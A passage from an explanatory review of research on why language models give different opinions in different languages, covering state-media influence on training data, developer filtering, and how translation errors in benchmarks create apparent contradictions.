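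Weeber and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 and found significant differences between languages on at most two of eight issues. The same model can therefore seem consistent on one questionnaire and inconsistent on another, so a single questionnaire isn't enough to show what a model's opinion is in French.

### Moral dilemmas

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 open models in six languages whether various actions were morally acceptable. They translated some of the dilemmas from English or Chinese collections. Another collection had answers from native speakers of each language, so they could check whether the models matched local opinion.

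The models' match with local opinion was scored using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If the models had adopted the values of each language's speakers, they should have matched local opinion about equally well in every language. The low Hindi score therefore suggests that the models perform worse in Hindi, not that they take on a distinctively Indian outlook, although Hindi speakers might also have disagreed more among themselves.

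The models' reasons varied less across languages than their judgments did. Farid and colleagues had a language model classify the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, which most often appealed to consequences in five languages and to duty in Hindi. An expert checked only 40 of these explanations, all in English or Hindi. A model can give a reason that had little to do with its answer, so the explanations are limited evidence of how it reached a judgment.

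### Politicians and disputed islands

Language makes a more obvious difference when the subject is a political conflict between countries. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

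In Chinese, the models were relatively favourable to supporters of China's government. In Russian, they were relatively favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and to critics of the European Union. The results in English, French and Spanish were very similar, which fits Weeber and colleagues' finding.

The developer's region also mattered in Buyl and colleagues' study, and the differences between regions generally resembled those between languages. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. The differences were larger when both language and region differed. For example, American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much less, perhaps partly because they included no models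 from Russia or the Arab world.

Models can directly contradict themselves when asked about the same territory in different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) presents 726 questions about 251 disputed territories and reports that models' answers vary with the language of the prompt. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), researchers asked GPT-4o about the Spratly Islands, which have six claimants. It answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, but named the People's Republic of China in Chinese.

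GPT-4o didn't simply choose the country where people speak the language, because Malaysia and the Philippines also claim some of the islands. Its answer in Chinese changed to "Vietnam" when the researchers supplied English documents, even though most of these were neutral or irrelevant. When there are six claimants and no agreed answer, a model's response may reflect which country's name it most readily associates with the islands, rather than a settled opinion about who owns them.

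### What pattern would each cause produce?

Several causes could make a model's opinions depend on the language. They should produce different patterns, though more than one could operate at once.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Native speakers write different things | Many models shift the same way on topics where the texts differ |
| State-controlled media | Models favour a government more in its country's language, mainly where the press is not free |
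| A filter applied to one language | One developer's models shift in that language, on the filtered topics |
| Post-training (training after pretraining) | The shifts differ between developers or between versions of a model |
| Shared test prompts | All models shift together, but a new translation changes the result |
| Reversed translations in training data | Individual claims flip in one language, with no common political direction |

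Amayuelas and colleagues found that many models shift together on particular topics, which could be due to differences in native text between languages or to the prompts the models shared. Levy Yeyati and colleagues' second translation makes it unlikely that prompts explain all such differences, but it can't show which explanation is right for Amayuelas and colleagues' larger study, which used different prompts and many more languages.

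### State media in the training data

In some languages, state media supply a large share of the text available for training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the web collections FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from known state media sites. The table shows their results for selected languages. They count an outlet as controlled if the government controls what it publishes, which excludes independent public broadcasters.

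| Language | Share of pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

By these figures, controlled outlets supplied about 10% of the Uyghur pages. Some of this text may not favour Beijing, because the database covers outlets from many countries, including American ones such as Radio Free Asia. State media made up only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones, because both languages have so much other text online.

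These contradictions come from the original writers, not from translation. Li and colleagues quote a Russian outlet saying Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian outlet saying Russia "annexed" it. Both examples are in English, so governments also promote their versions of events in foreign languages. When the researchers gave models text from a country's state media before asking territorial questions, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

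The percentages can understate the influence of state media because other sites copy their articles. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 1.64% of the documents shared long sequences of words with these articles, and only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

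To test whether such text can change a model's opinions, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three types of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two types of text had smaller effects.

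One of the Chinese-language prompts was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The training also affected answers in other languages, especially those that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the same number of articles might have less effect on a model trained on much more.

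Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants compared the answers and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The researchers also found the pattern in larger models and in the newest models available when they published.

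Across 37 countries, each with a language spoken mainly within its borders, models tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's own language if the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't establish the cause because countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Together with the pretraining experiment, though, it makes state media the best-supported explanation for why opinions about governments vary by language. The evidence is less useful for explaining why opinions on gender or public transport would vary.

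### Choices made by developers

Developers can create differences by filtering some languages more strictly than others. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers filtered its Russian training data to remove propaganda. They blocked listed websites, sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, and discarded groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

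Filtering text by subject probably removes some independent journalism as well as propaganda. With less Russian text about the war in Ukraine, the model might rely more on what it learned in other languages, so its Russian answers could become more like its Latvian or English ones. Such filtering can't explain a pattern that appears in models from many developers unless they all filter their data in a similar way.

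Post-training could also increase or reduce the differences. Weeber and colleagues' experiment suggests that English preference training makes a model's opinions move together across languages, at least Western European ones. But in Waight and colleagues' experiment, ordinary English post-training didn't remove the effect of the scripted Chinese news. A developer would probably have to train a model on the relevant political subjects to change its opinions about them.

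GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o shift in opposite directions in French, which shows that even one developer's models can behave very differently. Changes in post-training or in the pretraining data could be responsible, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about either to tell. The similarity among the 11 models in Amayuelas and colleagues' study is evidence that post-training choices unique to one company aren't the main cause. It doesn't rule out post-training, because companies may use similar methods and data.

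### Could reversed translations cause these differences?

Reversed translations usually wouldn't push a model's opinions in any particular political direction. Dropping the "not" from "We should not ban this party" produces a sentence that supports a ban, while dropping it from "We should not allow this party to stand" produces one that opposes a ban. Over many sentences, such errors would largely cancel out. The effects of scripted news add up, however, because it repeats the same message about the same leaders.

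Reversed sentences are probably also much rarer than state media in the languages where state media are common. Even by the high estimate, older translation systems reversed less than 1% of sentences, and only some of those would concern politics. As with facts, the many correct translations should make a model's opinions more alike across languages.

Models could share a pattern because they learned the same translation errors from the same web pages. A repeated error could even produce a consistent shift on one topic, for example if a translation system always reversed a common political slogan. But explaining the pattern across 14 topics and 16 languages would require many such errors, each common enough to outweigh the correct text in its language.

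Existing tests could easily miss smaller effects. Amayuelas and colleagues averaged ten passages on a broad topic, and Weeber and colleagues averaged answers to many statements. If a model had learned the opposite of one claim in Turkish, either kind of average would barely change. Finding the reversed claim would require comparing answers across languages for each statement separately.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared models' answers to a questionnaire in English and in its official Spanish translation. Five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57% of the total movement on the economic scale, counting moves in both directions. Isolated reversals would produce a few large changes like these. But some of the statements behind the largest changes differed in meaning between the two versions, so in those cases the models may have been answering different questions.

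## Could errors in the translated tests explain the differences?

Researchers usually translate their test questions, so some of the differences they find between languages could come from the tests instead of the models. One recent estimate is that translation errors lower accuracy by about four percentage points, which is enough to explain many of the small gaps between languages but not the largest ones. The errors are a bigger problem for anyone looking for contradictory beliefs, because if a translation drops a "not", a model with consistent beliefs will give opposite answers in the two languages and seem to contradict itself.

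### How a reversed question imitates a contradiction

Suppose a researcher asks a model in English whether honey is unsafe for babies under one, but the Turkish version has "safe" instead of "unsafe". The correct answers are then "yes" in English and "no" in Turkish, so a researcher who compares only the yeses and noes will record a contradiction even when the model gets both right. Asking again won't reveal the mistake, because the model will keep giving the same two answers. Rewording the faulty Turkish question won't either, because every new version will contain the same error.

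For yes-or-no questions, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the model truly agrees with itself in two languages, and *e* the share that one translation reverses. The answers match if the model agrees with itself on a correctly translated question, which happens in *c*(1 − *e*) of cases. They also match if it contradicts itself on a reversed question, because the two reversals cancel out. This adds (1 − *c*)*e*, so

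measured agreement = *c*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*)*e*

If the true agreement is 0.95 and the translation reverses 2% of the questions, the measured agreement is (0.95 × 0.98) + (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.932. The calculation assumes that the model answers each question as written and that translation errors are equally common in questions where it contradicts itself and questions where it doesn't.

The errors matter more when the model is more consistent, as the table shows.

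| True agreement | Questions reversed | Measured agreement | Apparent contradictions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 93.2% | 28% |
| 99% | 2% | 97.0% | 67% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 50% |

If the translation reverses questions as often as the model truly contradicts itself, half of the apparent contradictions are false. A 2% rate is probably high for a good current system, since the earlier estimate for a newer system was about 0.1% of sentences. But beliefs that a model learned from reversed web pages may be just as rare, in which case even a good translation would produce many of the apparent contradictions.

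### Altered questions in published tests

Translation errors sometimes change the correct answer in real tests. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) gave 12 models maths problems from a public collection in 11 languages. In one English problem, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese versions mention the puppies but not their spots, which changes the percentage of spotted puppies from 89% to 11%. No model gave the expected 89% in either language. The Bengali responses typically gave 11%, which is correct for the problem as translated.

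In another problem, eight apartments in each of five complexes are vacant in the English version, but every apartment is vacant in the Chinese, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. Beesetty found this error by comparing the numbers in the different translations. That check didn't catch the missing spots, because the translators had kept every number, and it would also miss a lost "not". The missing spots were found only because native speakers and a language model disagreed about why the models had failed in Bengali.

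When every model fails the same question in one language, the translation is the first thing to check. Someone still has to read the question to tell whether it was mistranslated, because models trained on the same web pages could have learned the same false claim.

In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) checked 228 questions from a Chinese version of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Two of the Chinese questions were unrelated to their English counterparts.

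Other errors come from the way developers translate the tests. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, criticise Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, because its developers translated questions and answers separately and corrected only about 20% of the machine translations by hand. In languages with grammatical gender, an adjective's ending may fit only one of the answer options. This can give away the right answer or point to a wrong one, so translation errors can raise scores as well as lower them.

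### What the errors cost on average

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy falls when a translated question contains an error. Eight models answered questions on science, maths and academic subjects in English and in machine translations into European languages. Several language models marked the errors in the translations. GPT-5.2 also marked faults in the English originals, because a question can be confusing even before translation. For example, one English question had "terrestrial plants" where its writer evidently meant "terrestrial planets".

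The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to 4,993 answers:

P(correct in translation) = σ(β₁*T* + β₂*S* + β₃*R* + *C*)

*T* is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, *S* is 1 if the English original has a fault, and *R* is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. *C* adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Accuracy was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower on questions with a marked translation error, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in English, the gap was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Faults in the English originals had a smaller and less certain effect, and ignoring them barely changed the results. By GPT-5.2's marking, 63% of the translated answers were to questions with an error, so the total loss was about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points.

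These are correlations, and difficult questions may also be harder to translate. Controlling for whether a model solved the English version only partly corrects for that. The error marking is also unreliable. When professional translators marked 225 of the translations, GPT-5.2's marks agreed with theirs at an F1 score of only 0.55. Agreement ranged from 0.34 in French to 0.78 in Slovenian, and the other three language models scored 0.23 or less on average. Some of the disagreement was about exactly which words were wrong, which matters less here because the regression uses only whether a question contains any error.

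The average also combines mild errors with serious ones. In one French question, "Wrong" became "Faux", which turned a moral judgment into one about true and false. Thellmann and colleagues didn't count reversals separately, but a reversal should do far more damage than a clumsy phrase. If a yes-or-no question were reversed, a model that knows the answer would be marked wrong every time.

Translation errors hardly changed the models' ranking, since they lowered every model's score by about the same amount. A translated test can therefore be good enough for choosing the best model in Turkish and still give a misleading comparison between performance in Turkish and in English.

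### When a translation is too close to English

A test with no serious errors can still mislead if its wording follows English too closely. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each option in a question. For two of the tests, Belebele and XNLI, they compared a human translation with a language model's translation of the same questions. Belebele tests reading comprehension. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so losing a "not" in translation would often change the right answer.

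| Test | English | Human translation | Language-model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil only | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese only | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On XNLI, the average gap from English shrank from 10.0 points to 4.1.

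Du and colleagues suggest that the language model's translations were easier because they stayed closer to the English. But the human translators could also have made mistakes or worded some questions confusingly, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. It also covers only two tests and one model used for translation. The true gap in Tamil could be nearer to either figure.

If closeness to English is the reason, machine-translated tests hide real weaknesses. A model might do well on Tamil that follows English phrasing but do poorly on the Tamil that people write. Such a test could also miss a contradiction between what the model learned from English pages and what it learned from Turkish ones. A literal translation might prompt the model to use what it learned in English, while a question in ordinary Turkish would lead it to repeat the false claim it learned in Turkish.

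Lin and colleagues describe a translated score as the product of two opposing effects:

translated score − score on natural text = gain from English clues − loss from translation errors

A difference of zero could mean that both effects are absent or that they cancel out. To isolate the effect of translation, the researchers had a language model rewrite 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on the questions they expected translation to affect most and fell by 1.5 points on those they expected it to affect least.

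The rise is weak evidence because the researchers chose the first group from questions that three models had all solved in English but at least one had failed in Chinese. Scores on such questions would probably have improved after any rewording. The rise is also evidence against the idea that English phrasing helps, since more natural Chinese should then have lowered the scores. Across all questions, the average gain was 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1.

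### Designing a better test

An independent second translation is one of the best protections against reversed questions. If two translators each reverse 2% of the questions at random, both will reverse the same question only 0.04% of the time. If a model answers the two Turkish versions of a question differently, one of them probably contains an error. Two similar translation systems offer less protection because they may both mistranslate the same idiom.

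Translating the question back into English is cheaper, but a person or a language model has to compare the meanings, because checking for an exact match misses many acceptable translations. Amayuelas and colleagues examined 450 back-translations of words that express a stance. Only 70 matched the original word, while 129 matched a synonym from the researchers' own list. "Supporting", for instance, could come back as "in favor of".

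Researchers can also pair each question with its negation. A consistent model should give opposite answers to "Is honey safe for babies?" and "Is honey unsafe for babies?" If the Turkish translation of the second question loses its negation, the two Turkish questions mean the same thing, and the model should answer both the same way. Models sometimes mishandle negation, so one model's identical answers don't prove that the translation is wrong. It would be stronger evidence of a translation error if many models gave identical answers in Turkish but opposite ones in English.

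Questions written by native speakers avoid translation, but they make languages harder to compare. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen-Max scored 72.7% on translated Chinese questions and 85.1% on questions from Chinese exams, while GPT-4o scored about 78% on both. The exams covered different material, so translation may not explain the gap between Qwen-Max's scores. To look for contradictory answers across languages, researchers could instead give native speakers of each language the same list of facts and have them write their own question about each one.

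Whatever the design, someone who knows both languages should read the questions behind the apparent contradictions. In the earlier example, with 95% true agreement and 2% of the questions reversed, they would need to read only about 68 of 1,000 questions. They would find that 19 of the apparent contradictions came from the translation and 49 from the model. They would miss only one real contradiction, which a reversed question had hidden. Asking the model to answer in a full sentence would make the checking easier, because "No, honey is not safe for babies" shows which question the model was answering.

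### Which findings are safe

Weeber and colleagues took the most care over negation. Following a method from *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), they tested each political statement in its original wording, in three paraphrases, in a negated form and as its opposite. They also accounted for whether a statement was a translation, which significantly affected the models' answers. But they used the negated statements to exclude unreliable models, not to find bad translations, so a "not" lost in translation would have made a model seem less reliable. The study's main result was that there were few differences between languages. Reversed questions mostly create such differences, so they are unlikely to explain this result.

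Amayuelas and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to translation errors because they had only one translation of their prompts in each language. Two kinds of automatic check both flagged 124 of the 1,770 translated phrases, and 94 of these told the model which side to take. Because every model received the same phrases, errors in them could have inflated the apparent effect of language. The researchers acknowledge that only a second translation could separate the effect of the language from the effect of their wording.

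Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a second translation, and most of the clearest political shifts remained. People checked the translated questions in ECLeKTic, the test based on facts from a single Wikipedia edition. The best model still lost about a quarter of its correct answers when the language changed, several times the average loss that Thellmann and colleagues estimated.

Reversed questions are also unlikely to explain GPT-4o-mini's six-point gap between English and Turkish in the true-or-false test by Zhao and colleagues. If the model knew the answers equally well in both languages, about 12% of the Turkish questions would have to be reversed for reversals alone to produce that gap.

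Experiments that compare a model before and after training avoid most of the problem. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, a badly worded question could have affected every model's answers, but it can't explain why the model trained on government-scripted news became more favourable to the government.
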